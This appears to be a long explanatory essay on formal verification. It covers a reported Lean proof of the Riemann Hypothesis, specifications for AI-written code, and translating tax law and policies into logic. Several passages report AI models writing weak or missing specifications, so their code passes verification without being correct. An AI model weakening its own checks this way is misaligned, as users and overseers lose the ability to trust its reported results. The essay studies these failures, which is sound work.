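The review of the theorem and its assumptions took about a day, though Hindustan Times had expected it to take weeks. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof, which at least showed that they were all discussing the same proof.

According to Sutherland's log, all 175,187 files compiled without errors. Nanoda accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over 3. Lean4lean accepted every file, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on November 22 the official kernel was still re-checking the full export in Sutherland's run. The joint statement, issued the day before, already lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, so somebody else had presumably finished that check sooner.

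The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's note also claims the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and Sutherland checked his library against five target statements, some of which concern this broader version. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that these broader targets cover Dirichlet L-functions, the family used in the proof of Dirichlet's theorem, but not the much wider classes of functions with similar conjectures. "Generalized" can refer to either, so a reader has to read the target statement to know which version Alpöge proved.

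Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions produced with Claude. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* gives about 76,000 lines for the compact version and 300,000 for the one meant for readers. Some parts use entirely different arguments from the original. Both versions keep the same five main statements, so nobody had to work out again what the theorem meant. Checking the new code only required running the comparison and the proof checkers, and it passed.

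In the accompanying note, Alpöge wrote that a full written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. He later said that this was a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The confusion did not affect the theorem, because the note was not machine-checked.

People are only beginning to understand the argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page account with help from three AI systems, but it still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz describes two more expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, which were also written largely with AI and have not had a complete independent review. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told reporters that he was excited but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*,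 Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says he doesn't yet understand why the theorem is true, but a computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does, so he will very probably accept a proof that passes its check.

On November 22 the Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved, and in early December International Business Times reported that the Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete. As with Navier–Stokes, the rules require publication, and it's not obvious what a journal would publish. Even the shortened code has no accompanying paper, and IT之家 reported that no mathematician had read it in full.

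### Why a short statement was enough

A traditional referee has to follow the proof to look for mistakes. Here the kernel and several other checkers checked the proof, and people had to judge only whether one definition in Mathlib correctly stated the Riemann Hypothesis. The definition is three lines long, and its most complicated ingredient, the zeta function, is completely determined by simple theorems. The conjecture is also 167 years old, so mathematicians have had time to agree on what it means and work out its consequences. Experts in both Lean and number theory had examined the formal version before anyone had a proof to defend.

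The length of the proof was therefore almost irrelevant, because a proof's line count, whether 76,000 or 17 million, doesn't affect whether the target is right.

In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents began writing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved on paper in the 1990s. Anthropic (2026) reports that the proof has 13 million lines of code, uses the three standard axioms, and was checked with Comparator and nanoda. Buzzard compiled the code himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathlib also contains a vetted statement of the theorem.

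### When there is no agreed target

Most theorems aren't like this. In Rute's thread on the Lean forum, Timothy Chow distinguishes proving a famous open problem from proving a new lemma (an intermediate result) in somebody's preprint. Everyone knows beforehand what the theorem should be for the famous problem. But the lemma may never have been stated before, and its author may have invented both the claim and the concepts in it.

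Each step of the procedure then gives less assurance. Comparator can confirm that the code proves the lemma in the target file, but the author of the proof has usually written that file too, and it is no more trustworthy than the person or system that wrote it. The definitions are new, so nobody has tested them on other theorems. There are no known equivalent forms, and perhaps only a few people could recognise a wrong consequence. The Lean community's checklist requires a Lean expert to confirm the meaning of any theorem whose statement isn't already in Mathlib. For an obscure lemma, that expert may also need to be a specialist in the field, and may have to spend more time on the statement than the result is worth.

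The author can still make the reader's job easier by putting the statement and its definitions in a small file that imports only Mathlib, and by adding examples of what each definition includes and excludes. A second person can also write the statement independently from the informal text. If the two writers prove their versions equivalent before either version has a proof, a mistake can survive only if both versions contain it. Shared mistakes do happen, particularly when the informal text is ambiguous or both writers use the same model, but they are much less likely than a mistake by one writer.

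The Fermat proof has many statements in this category. The Next Web reports that Claude's agents proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. Nobody needed to know whether those were well named or meant what a reader might think, because the final theorem doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the steps. But if a mathematician cites one of them in a paper, its meaning matters, and it has never had the scrutiny that the final statement received.

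### Collections of targets

The obvious way to extend the favourable case is to write more target statements in advance. Mathlib includes a few famous ones, and Formal Conjectures adds open research problems from many fields. The American Institute of Mathematics lists problems in number theory, including the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean website has a public leaderboard for hard formalization problems, to which anyone can submit solutions. Readers can expand each entry to see the statements that a system proved and, where available, its proofs. The leading system, Axiom Math's prover, had solved 264 problems in the main benchmark.

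A collection's reliability depends on how carefully people check its statements. Even Formal Conjectures, which has expert reviewers, has needed many corrections, and most problems attract fewer careful readers than the Riemann Hypothesis. A useful reference entry needs a date, an author, a fixed version of Mathlib and a record of every later change. Without that record, a prover could solve an early, faulty version while a reader compares the result with the corrected one, or the reverse.

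Public collections of formal statements help least when a question is new. A scheduling company, for example, is unlikely to find its problem in one. It could still ask someone other than the prover to write the target statement, then test that statement on a few schedules whose outcome it already knows.

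## What does a proof about software leave open?

The scheduling company probably wants a theorem less than it wants software that assigns jobs correctly every day, and it may have to get that software from a supplier or an AI system it has no reason to trust. In 1997 a computer scientist worked out how a supplier could send a program together with a proof about it.

### Code that comes with a proof

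George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes programs that run in the core of an operating system, where one bad memory access can crash the whole machine. One example is a packet filter, a small program that picks out the network traffic an application needs. At the time, a common way to run an untrusted filter safely was to interpret it one instruction at a time and check every memory access, which is slow.

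Under Necula's scheme, the owner of the machine publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read. The supplier sends machine code and a proof. The recipient computes a formula from the code, called the verification condition, and checks that the proof proves it. Write $P$ for the policy and $c$ for the code. Necula shows that

$$\vdash \mathrm{VC}(P,c) \;\Longrightarrow\; c \text{ obeys } P$$

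A supplier can't substitute a proof about some other program, because the recipient computes the formula from the code that arrived. If someone alters the code in transit, either the check fails or the altered code is still safe. The filters need no checks while they run, and Necula's were ten times faster than interpreted ones.

With any proof-carrying answer, the recipient can decide what the proof must establish, while the supplier does the hard work of finding it. Checking the proof takes little computation. A digital signature would only identify the sender, who may be careless or malicious. The recipient still has to trust the proof checker, the policy, and the program that computes the verification condition, since a bug in that program would lead to a proof of the wrong formula.

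One safety policy can cover every program, so experts can write it once and examine it carefully. But a program can satisfy the policy without doing its job, as a packet filter that rejects every packet would. To check whether a program does its job, someone has to write a specification of that job.

### Specifying a sorting routine

Sorting a list of numbers is about as simple as a useful job gets. An obvious specification is that the output must be in increasing order:

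```lean
def lazySort (_ : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem lazySort_ordered (xs : List ℕ) :
    (lazySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem is that no number in the output of `lazySort` is larger than a later one. It is true because `lazySort` ignores its input and returns the empty list.

We could also require the output to have the same length as the input, but then a routine could turn 3, 1, 3 into 0, 0, 0. If we add that the same values must appear in both lists, it could still return 1, 1, 3. The right condition is that every value appears equally often in both lists, which makes the output a rearrangement of the input:

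```lean
def Sorts (f : List ℕ → List ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

Only one output now satisfies the specification for each input, so there is nothing left to add about the result. (This is true of numbers. If you sort customers by surname, two Smiths can come out in either order, and you may care which.)

However, a routine that tries every possible ordering until it finds an increasing one also satisfies `Sorts`. For 20 different numbers there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orderings, so at a billion per second the routine could take 77 years. Lean requires a proof that the routine eventually finishes, but not that it finishes within any particular time.

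Another condition on `f` can't fix this. Any two functions that satisfy `Sorts` give the same output for every input, and in Lean that makes them equal, so nothing provable about one can be false of the other. Speed is a property of the program's text and how a machine runs it. To prove anything about speed, the author has to make the routine count its own steps and return the count with the result:

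```lean
def Fast (f : List ℕ → List ℕ × ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).2 ≤ xs.length * Nat.clog 2 xs.length
```

This allows at most 20 million comparisons for sorting a list of a million numbers, a limit that merge sort, a standard fast method, can meet. But a slow routine that always reports a count of 0 also satisfies `Fast`. The count is meaningful only if every operation adds to it automatically, and somebody has to check that the program was written that way.

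Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) presents a free model for writing Lean proofs. One example concerns AVL trees, a data structure that stays balanced to keep searches fast. The model proved that inserting an item takes at most about 48 steps per level of the tree, plus a constant. These steps are units in a formal model, so the theorem doesn't give a time in seconds.

Memory use needs a separate analysis, because lists in Lean can be arbitrarily long but real machines run out of space. Secrecy may also need its own theorem. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives the example of an encryption library whose running time varies slightly with the secret key. The library returns all the right answers and passes every test, but an attacker who times it can learn something about the key.

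### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of data on several servers and came with machine-checked proofs. The rules that keep such servers in agreement are notoriously hard to implement.

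They found 16 bugs, but none in the implementation of those rules. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 bugs of that kind. The comparison is rough, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users to report problems.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Verdi's shim damaged the old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. The proofs were valid, but they relied on false assumptions about the verified code's surroundings.

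Fonseca and colleagues count one crash among the shim bugs although it happened in a function generated from verified code. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another used this function to list the requests the first had missed. The function called itself once for each entry and ran out of memory. In the logic, where memory is unlimited, the function returns the correct list.

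Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's servers ignored repeated copies of a request, as most users would want, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they defined the guarantee differently.

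The other three were in the verification tools. In one case, a build tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early, so if the prover crashed, the tool reported success for any program.

Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. The Verdi and Chapar proofs were never meant to show that the servers would keep responding. Like a prover that never answers, a crashed server gives no wrong answers.

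### A bug in a program that Lean had proved correct

In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with minimal human guidance. De Moura presents the result, now called lean-zip, as evidence that AI can turn production software into verified software. Its main theorem is that, for any data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level $\ell$,

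$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d,\ell)) = d$$

The theorem guarantees that decompressing what lean-zip has compressed always gives back the original. That is valuable, but two functions that copy their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so it alone doesn't show that the files get smaller or that other software can read them. Part of the evidence that the Lean version behaves like zlib is that it passed the library's existing tests.

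The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, while an attacker can send any file. That April, the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent fuzz the program, running it on huge numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks, as he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that they wouldn't lead the agent to stop looking for bugs too early.

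After more than 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code and two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashed trying to reserve that much memory.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store $n$ bytes, it reserved $24 + n$, using 64-bit arithmetic that returns to 0 after $2^{64}-1$. For the largest possible $n$,

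$$24 + (2^{64}-1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. A theorem about lean-zip couldn't have exposed it, because proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime works.

The post's title overstates the failure, since neither bug contradicts the theorem. However, the clean result for lean-zip's own code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it might seem, because Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems, and a search for crashes would probably miss a wrong answer.

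In June, slides from Lean (2026) gave a version of the theorem without the one-gigabyte limit. The caller now sets a maximum output size, and the theorem covers all data up to that size. De Moura had expected the old limit to disappear, because it came from how Claude had built its proof, not from the compression method.

### When the model writes the specification

When Claude wrote lean-zip, it had a published file format and an existing library to copy. A model given only a plain request has to write the specification as well as the code and the proof.

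Models do much better when they are given a specification, but their success rate varies widely with the verification language. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), on one set of 157 tasks, GPT-5 solved 76.4% in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and 30.7% in Verus, a verifier for Rust. On a different set of 4,006 tasks in Lean, it solved 38.0%.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write the code, the specification and the proof for 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51% of them, but an adequate specification for only 57.16% and a proof for 13.82%. It got all three right for 6.76%. Much stronger models have come out since the paper was published in May. The proof rate in particular is probably out of date, since Claude agents have now proved Fermat's Last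 Theorem in Lean.

A weak specification is more dangerous than a failed proof, which at least alerts the user. Weakening a specification makes the proof easier, as weakening a statement does in mathematics. In one of Xie and colleagues' problems, a program must find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 twice if the number is absent. An early version of their own specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted the answer −9 and −8. Tests found 60 such incomplete specifications that human experts had already reviewed. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 made almost the same mistake. Its specification allowed results below −1, and its code then satisfied that specification.

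A specification can also be missing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system for writing code in Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of those had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the result. Dafny had shown that these programs were well formed and would finish, but not that their answers were right.

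Vempaty and colleagues object to reporting the 99.1% as if it measured correctness. They don't blame the earlier system, whose instructions to the model never included a postcondition. In their own system, every accepted program has a postcondition tied to a separate specification, but 11.5% of accepted programs on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Flawed specifications are the most likely cause, although some failures could come from faulty tests or mistakes in converting the code to Rust.

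What a model sees before it writes a specification also matters. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a task description and code that was sometimes wrong. When the code was wrong, the models sometimes wrote specifications that repeated its mistake or were too weak to expose it. A user could then receive a valid proof that faulty code meets its specification.

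### Trying to break a specification

The seven-line change to IronFleet suggests a good way to test a specification. If you can delete a feature and the program still passes verification, the specification doesn't cover that feature. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and runs the verifier again. The average number of attempts it needed to find the IronFleet gap ranged from 18 to 8,015, depending on which function they told it to alter.

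Newer projects use the same idea. *P³* (2026) keeps a specification for a real open-source program only if it fits the original program and rejects altered versions that behave differently. A language model also looks for specifications that are trivial or irrelevant. Xie and colleagues instead turn the postcondition into a program and run it on thousands of wrong answers, all of which it should reject. This test would catch `lazySort` immediately, but it can only catch wrong answers that a person or program has generated.

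A more thorough method is to prove that the model's specification is equivalent to an expert's. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that an expert must first write a specification, which may contain mistakes, and that even the best models rarely manage such proofs. If an expert has to write a specification anyway, there is also much less reason to have the model write one.

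### Finding bugs with doubtful specifications

A faulty specification does less harm when the aim is to find bugs. Mistral AI built a system that translates Rust code into Lean. Leanstral 1.5 then guesses what the programmer intended, writes properties that the code should have, and tries four times to prove each one. If every attempt fails, it tries four times to prove that the code lacks the property.

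Across 57 open-source repositories, the system flagged 47 violated properties. Eleven pointed to genuine bugs, 5 of which nobody had reported on GitHub. One was in a function that added 1 to its input, which overflows when the input is the largest 64-bit number. Depending on how it was compiled, the program either crashed or silently produced a wrong value. Mistral AI claims that testing would typically miss a case like this, although the largest possible input is one of the first a careful tester would try.

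The other 36 violations, about three-quarters of the total, were false alarms. The model had presumably guessed wrong about what many of those programs were for. A developer can read a false alarm and dismiss it, so these mistakes only waste time. But if the model guesses a property that is too weak and then proves it, no violation is reported, and a user who takes the proof as a guarantee won't learn of the mistake.

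### The case for verified AI-written code

De Moura argues for verification because AI now writes so much code. In February 2026 he put AI's share of new code at Google and Microsoft at 25–30%, and he thinks people have stopped reading AI-written code carefully. Tests cover only some inputs, and an adversary who can study the tests can plant a bug that passes them. A proof covers every input, so de Moura claims that it "cannot be gamed".

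Trusting a proof about software is reasonable if the specification is fixed and the checker is sound. But a model that also writes the specification can pass the check by weakening it. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), which tests models on 400 problems in four programming languages, finds that checking code only against the model's own specification misses failures.

De Moura expects writing specifications to become the main work of engineers, and suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. The AI then writes a fast program and proves that the two always give the same result. For sorting, the slow program could take each number and insert it where it belongs. An engineer who can't read logical formulas can read that program and try it on examples. But a program settles every detail, including ones nobody cares about, such as which of two Smiths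 comes first in a list sorted by surname. The fast program will also reproduce any misunderstanding in the slow one.

Sceptics who have written formal proofs answer that formal code can be as sloppy as any other code. If a program is too complicated for a model to verify, the model may verify a simpler version instead and miss bugs that were in the complicated parts. If the original is in Python or C, the proof is usually about a translation of it, and the evidence that the two behave alike often comes from ordinary tests. De Moura would avoid the translation by writing software in Lean from the start, but users would still have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime.

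It is also hard to decide how much of the system to cover. A proof can include the compiler, then the processor, then the memory chips, where attackers can sometimes corrupt data by repeatedly reading nearby cells. Each layer makes the statement being proved longer, and a person has to review all of it.

I think both sides are right, but about different software. A proof is most useful when the specification is much simpler than the code and unlikely to change, as it is for sorting, compression and the rules that keep servers in agreement. Proofs also have their best record there, since Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the rules for server agreement. A proof is less useful for software whose purpose is hard to define.

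The scheduling company can easily specify that no machine may run two jobs at once, but a program that schedules no jobs satisfies that specification. The company can add that every job must appear, and then that jobs must meet their deadlines. But if two customers' jobs can't both be on time, nobody can prove that the program gets it right until someone at the company decides who waits. De Moura makes the same point about medical devices and voting systems, where the specification contains value judgements. Writing these judgements down formally lets other people see and challenge them, but a proof that the software follows a rule isn't evidence that the rule is fair.

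## Could answers about laws, taxes and policies carry proofs?

The scheduling company couldn't prove that its software treats late jobs correctly until someone decided which customer should wait. In law, taxation and company policy, people have already made many such decisions and written them down as rules. A system could therefore prove that an answer follows from the rules, even if the rules are unfair.

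### A tax rule and its proof

First, someone translates the rules into logic. When a question arrives, a person or a language model translates its facts into the same terms. A program then derives the answer, and the system returns it with the facts and rules it used. Translating the rules takes a lot of work, but the result serves every later question, so it is worth having experts review it. The facts of each question need a new translation, which usually nobody reviews.

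Take an American tax rule. People can subtract the state and local taxes they have paid from the income on which they owe federal tax, but only up to a limit. For 2025 the limit is $40,000, minus 30% of any income above $500,000, and it never falls below $10,000. (Married people who file separately get half of each amount.) Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models translate this rule into Lean along with 26 tax forms. Here is a simplified version:

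```lean
def cap (income : ℚ) : ℚ :=
  max 10000 (40000 - 3 / 10 * max 0 (income - 500000))

def deduction (income paid : ℚ) : ℚ := min paid (cap income)

theorem answer (income paid : ℚ) (h₁ : income = 550000) (h₂ : paid = 32000) :
    deduction income paid = 25000 := by
  subst h₁ h₂; norm_num [deduction, cap, max_def, min_def]
```

The taxpayer earned $50,000 more than the threshold, and 30% of that is $15,000, so the limit is $25,000. They paid $32,000 and can deduct $25,000 of it. The two definitions contain the rule, and the hypotheses `h₁` and `h₂` contain the facts. The taxpayer can check this proof-carrying answer without trusting whoever produced it.

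A person still has to judge whether the facts are right. If the taxpayer forgot an investment account and actually earned $600,000, the limit is $10,000. The theorem is still true for the income originally reported, but it doesn't give this taxpayer's limit.

A person also has to judge whether the words of the rule apply. Suppose $10,000 of the $32,000 was a charge for connecting the house to the city's sewers. The deduction is $25,000 if that charge counts as a tax, but only $22,000 if it counts as a fee, because the remaining $22,000 is then all the taxpayer paid in tax. Lean is given a number called `paid` and can't check which payments belong in it.

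The translation of the rule can also be wrong. The law uses "modified" adjusted gross income, which adds back some income earned abroad. Han and colleagues' system generated a program that uses ordinary adjusted gross income instead, with a comment that treats the two as roughly the same. They are equal for most people. But for someone with $500,000 of ordinary income and another $50,000 excluded as foreign earnings, the program would calculate a limit of $40,000 when the legal limit is $25,000.

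Once a rule is written in logic, people can also prove that it has certain properties for every taxpayer. *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* describes a prototype that infers general properties of the French income tax using a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In the American rule, someone who paid at least $40,000 in state taxes loses $300 of deduction for every extra $1,000 they earn between $500,000 and $600,000. Each extra $1,000 therefore adds $1,300 to their taxable income, which few people would notice from reading the rule.

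### Writing exceptions as the law does

Most legal rules have exceptions, which are awkward to write in ordinary logic. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language designed for rules with exceptions. Its main example is Section 121 of the US tax code, which covers the profit people make when they sell their home. If the seller owned the home and used it as their main residence for at least two of the previous five years, up to $250,000 of the profit is free of income tax. Later paragraphs of the section raise the limit to $500,000 for many married couples and for some widowed people who sell within two years of their spouse's death.

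If someone translated these paragraphs one by one as plain "if … then" statements, a recent widow's limit would be both $250,000 and $500,000. The rules would contradict each other, and a contradiction proves everything. Catala uses default logic instead, where a rule has the form

$$\frac{a\,:\,b_1,\dots,b_n}{c}$$

This means that if $a$ holds and nothing known rules out any of the conditions $b_1,\dots,b_n$, we conclude $c$. Catala also ranks the rules, so the exception for widows overrides the general limit. The programmer can then write the code in the same order as the law, with each paragraph next to its translation, and a lawyer can compare the two.

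Adding a fact can overturn a default conclusion, but never a mathematical theorem. If a widow doesn't mention her husband's death, a system that treats unmentioned facts as false will give her the $250,000 limit. A useful certificate should therefore list the exceptions the system assumed did not apply.

Programmers and tax lawyers needed four two-hour sessions to translate about 15% of Section 121, including the most-used exceptions. Merigoux and colleagues also translated the French family-benefits rules, which come from 27 articles of law and various orders. Their program agreed with the government's online simulator on every test case they compared. But when they read the simulator's source code, they found that it applied an income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, where the law has no such cap. The developers then fixed the mistake.

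People can miss mistakes in Catala code as well. Merigoux and colleagues planted an error that reversed a comparison in the Section 121 program, then showed the program to 18 French law students who had never programmed and were unfamiliar with the American law. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of them had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging after two hours of training, but the other five students were ready to certify a program that was wrong.

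Merigoux and colleagues proved that the core steps of Catala's compiler are correct, so the compiled program should behave as the Catala code specifies. No proof covers the translation of the law into that code. In *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (2022), Merigoux treats this translation as a case of the general problem of specifying software, and leaves it to the programmer to capture both the letter and the intent of the law.

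Some of the programmer's choices are easy to overlook. Catala counts periods in days, so the programmer must decide how many days "2 years" is. That choice matters to a person who sells one day too early. *Rules, Computation and Politics* reports on researchers who rebuilt the calculation of French housing benefits because they couldn't see the official code. They found three types of small choices that programmers had made without anyone noticing.

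### How often models mistranslate rules and facts

If people have translated the rules by hand, a model only has to translate the facts. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 100 tax calculations and 270 yes-or-no questions about American tax law. Each of twelve models wrote the facts and the question in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and a Prolog program combined them with the hand-written rules.

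The final tax was wrong in 12% to 28% of the calculations, depending on the model, and the yes-or-no answer was wrong in 13% to 19% of cases. The same rules, applied by the same program, produced the reference answers, so nearly all of these errors presumably came from translation.

Most of the models did better on yes-or-no questions when they answered directly than when they used Prolog, but they may have seen the questions in training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the numbers in the cases and the rules and retested the models. On yes-or-no questions that involve calculation, GPT-5's direct accuracy fell from 98% to 73%, while its accuracy with Prolog stayed at 95%.

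Having the model translate the rules as well adds errors. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) let a system decline to answer when its program failed a check. According to Kordjamshidi and colleagues' summary of the results, GPT-5 with its own translation of the rules got 53% of the tax amounts right and 13% wrong, and declined the rest. With hand-written rules it got 50% right and 2% wrong. Of the answers it gave, about 20% were wrong with its own translation and about 4% with hand-written rules, which is a good reason to have experts write or correct the rules.

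Newer models can translate much larger sets of rules. Han and colleagues split each tax form into its numbered cells, had a model write one Lean function per cell, and ran the functions on returns that accountants had prepared. For 2025, GPT-6's first translation gave completely correct results for 95% of the returns. Claude Opus 5.5's did so for 52.5%, and the one by Qwen 3.6 8B, a small open model, did so for none. When GPT-6 worked out returns directly, with web search but no Lean program, it got 66% right. This comparison is rough because, judging by the percentages, the tests with and without Lean seem to have used different numbers of returns.

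Han and colleagues then had the models repair their programs by comparing them with a separate set of worked examples. This brought GPT-6 to 100% and greatly improved most of the others. But one kind of debugging made GPT-6 worse on the 2024 forms, where it fell from 100% to 86%. A single wrong cell can make many returns wrong. For example, GPT-5.5 got the refund line wrong and so failed every return with a refund.

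The test returns exercised about 73% of the programs' branches, so even a score of 100% leaves some situations unchecked. A proof can cover those too. Han and colleagues picked 50 cells at random from Claude Opus 5.5's program and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to prove that each one always gives the same result as a reference program. It succeeded for 43 and found counterexamples for the other seven. Six of these came from errors in Opus 5.5's program and one from an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000. Because the proofs only compare the two programs, they would miss a mistake that both share.

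They chose forms over statutes because forms are more concrete and need less interpretation. But forms have less legal authority, so a proof that an answer follows from a form doesn't show that it follows from the law.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service that applies this method to chatbots. A company uploads its policy, and language models translate it into logical rules, which the company's experts can correct. When the chatbot answers a customer, three models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, a solver first checks whether the premises contradict the rules, and reports any contradiction separately. Otherwise, it returns "Valid" if the conclusion follows from the rules and premises, "Invalid" if its opposite follows, and "Satisfiable" if neither does.

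*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), Amazon's own paper about the service, gives the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off and pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents each and use them as dollars for up to half of the fee, but then the discount is only 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether they can visit, and it says they don't have enough.

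Without credits, the senior pays $32.50 plus tax, or $35.75, which is too much. With 15 credits, the admission fee is $38.13, but the senior pays $9 for the credits and $23.13 in cash, which comes to $35.34 with tax, so the senior can get in. The service returned "Satisfiable" and showed one scenario with credits and one without. Two Claude models were asked to judge the chatbot's answer, and both wrongly accepted it.

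Amazon makes strong claims for the service. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still gives the 99% figure. There appears to be no published independent test. An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4%, which they define as

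$$1-\frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}} = 1-\frac{10}{1689}$$

A system that approves nothing would score 100% on this measure. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. It approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. An and colleagues defend the measure because their customers want to know how likely a request is to lead to a wrong approval. They also report the low approval rate for correct answers and argue that a company can revise the unapproved answers or pass them to a person. But a customer who reads "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" would hardly expect the service to miss 85% of correct answers.

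A plain language-model judge that required three votes to agree was wrong in 7.6% of its approvals and approved 32% of the correct answers. At this level, the logic-based service was modestly more reliable than the judge but approved fewer than half as many correct answers. The solver's reasoning is exact, but it can't correct a bad translation. Without the agreement rule, the service made 27 wrong approvals instead of 10.

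The benchmark isn't public, and nobody had corrected the translated policies. In a small trial on Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of expert work raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and removed both wrong approvals. But the trial included only 18 incorrect answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15%. Reviewing a long document would take far more work, since a 274-page one produced 1,467 rules.

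The service returns the rules that justify a verdict, but these don't quite amount to a proof in the sense that Lean provides one. An and colleagues say that a theorem prover could use the rules to check the verdict independently. A customer who doesn't run that check is trusting Amazon's solver.

### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a more basic difficulty in 1958 with an imaginary rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car. But does it cover a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car? Hart later said that legal terms have an "open texture", which means that they have clear cases and a fringe of cases that the words don't settle. In logic the rule is

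$$\forall x\,(\text{Vehicle}(x) \Rightarrow \neg\text{MayEnter}(x))$$

A proof that the vehicle ban covers roller skates needs the premise that roller skates are vehicles, which logic alone can't supply. The translator could define a vehicle as anything with a motor. A program could then settle every case, but it would ban an electric wheelchair and allow a horse-drawn cart. A checked theorem about the wheelchair would follow from the definition, but the definition may well be a misformalization of the rule.

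Rules can also conflict, or leave the decision to an official. If a tax office "may" waive a penalty for a good reason, a proof can show at most that the office has the power to waive it. Company policies have similar gaps. *interwhen* (2026), which turns policies into automatic checks and uses Lean for verification, gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that is hard to check.

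Another obstacle is that the system may have no symbol for something the rule mentions. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports that this was the main limitation in translating driving law. The project also removed 48% of the examples in existing benchmarks because they were ambiguous or inconsistent, so published error rates for such translations may partly reflect flaws in the benchmarks.

### What a system can do about open terms

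Merigoux and colleagues restrict Catala to provisions that describe a calculation and need little interpretation, such as those on taxes, family benefits and pensions. But these provisions can also contain terms that are open to interpretation. Section 121 depends on a "principal residence", and somebody who divides the year between two homes may not know which one qualifies. The Catala program takes as input the dates when the home was the principal residence, so the person who enters them makes the legal judgement.

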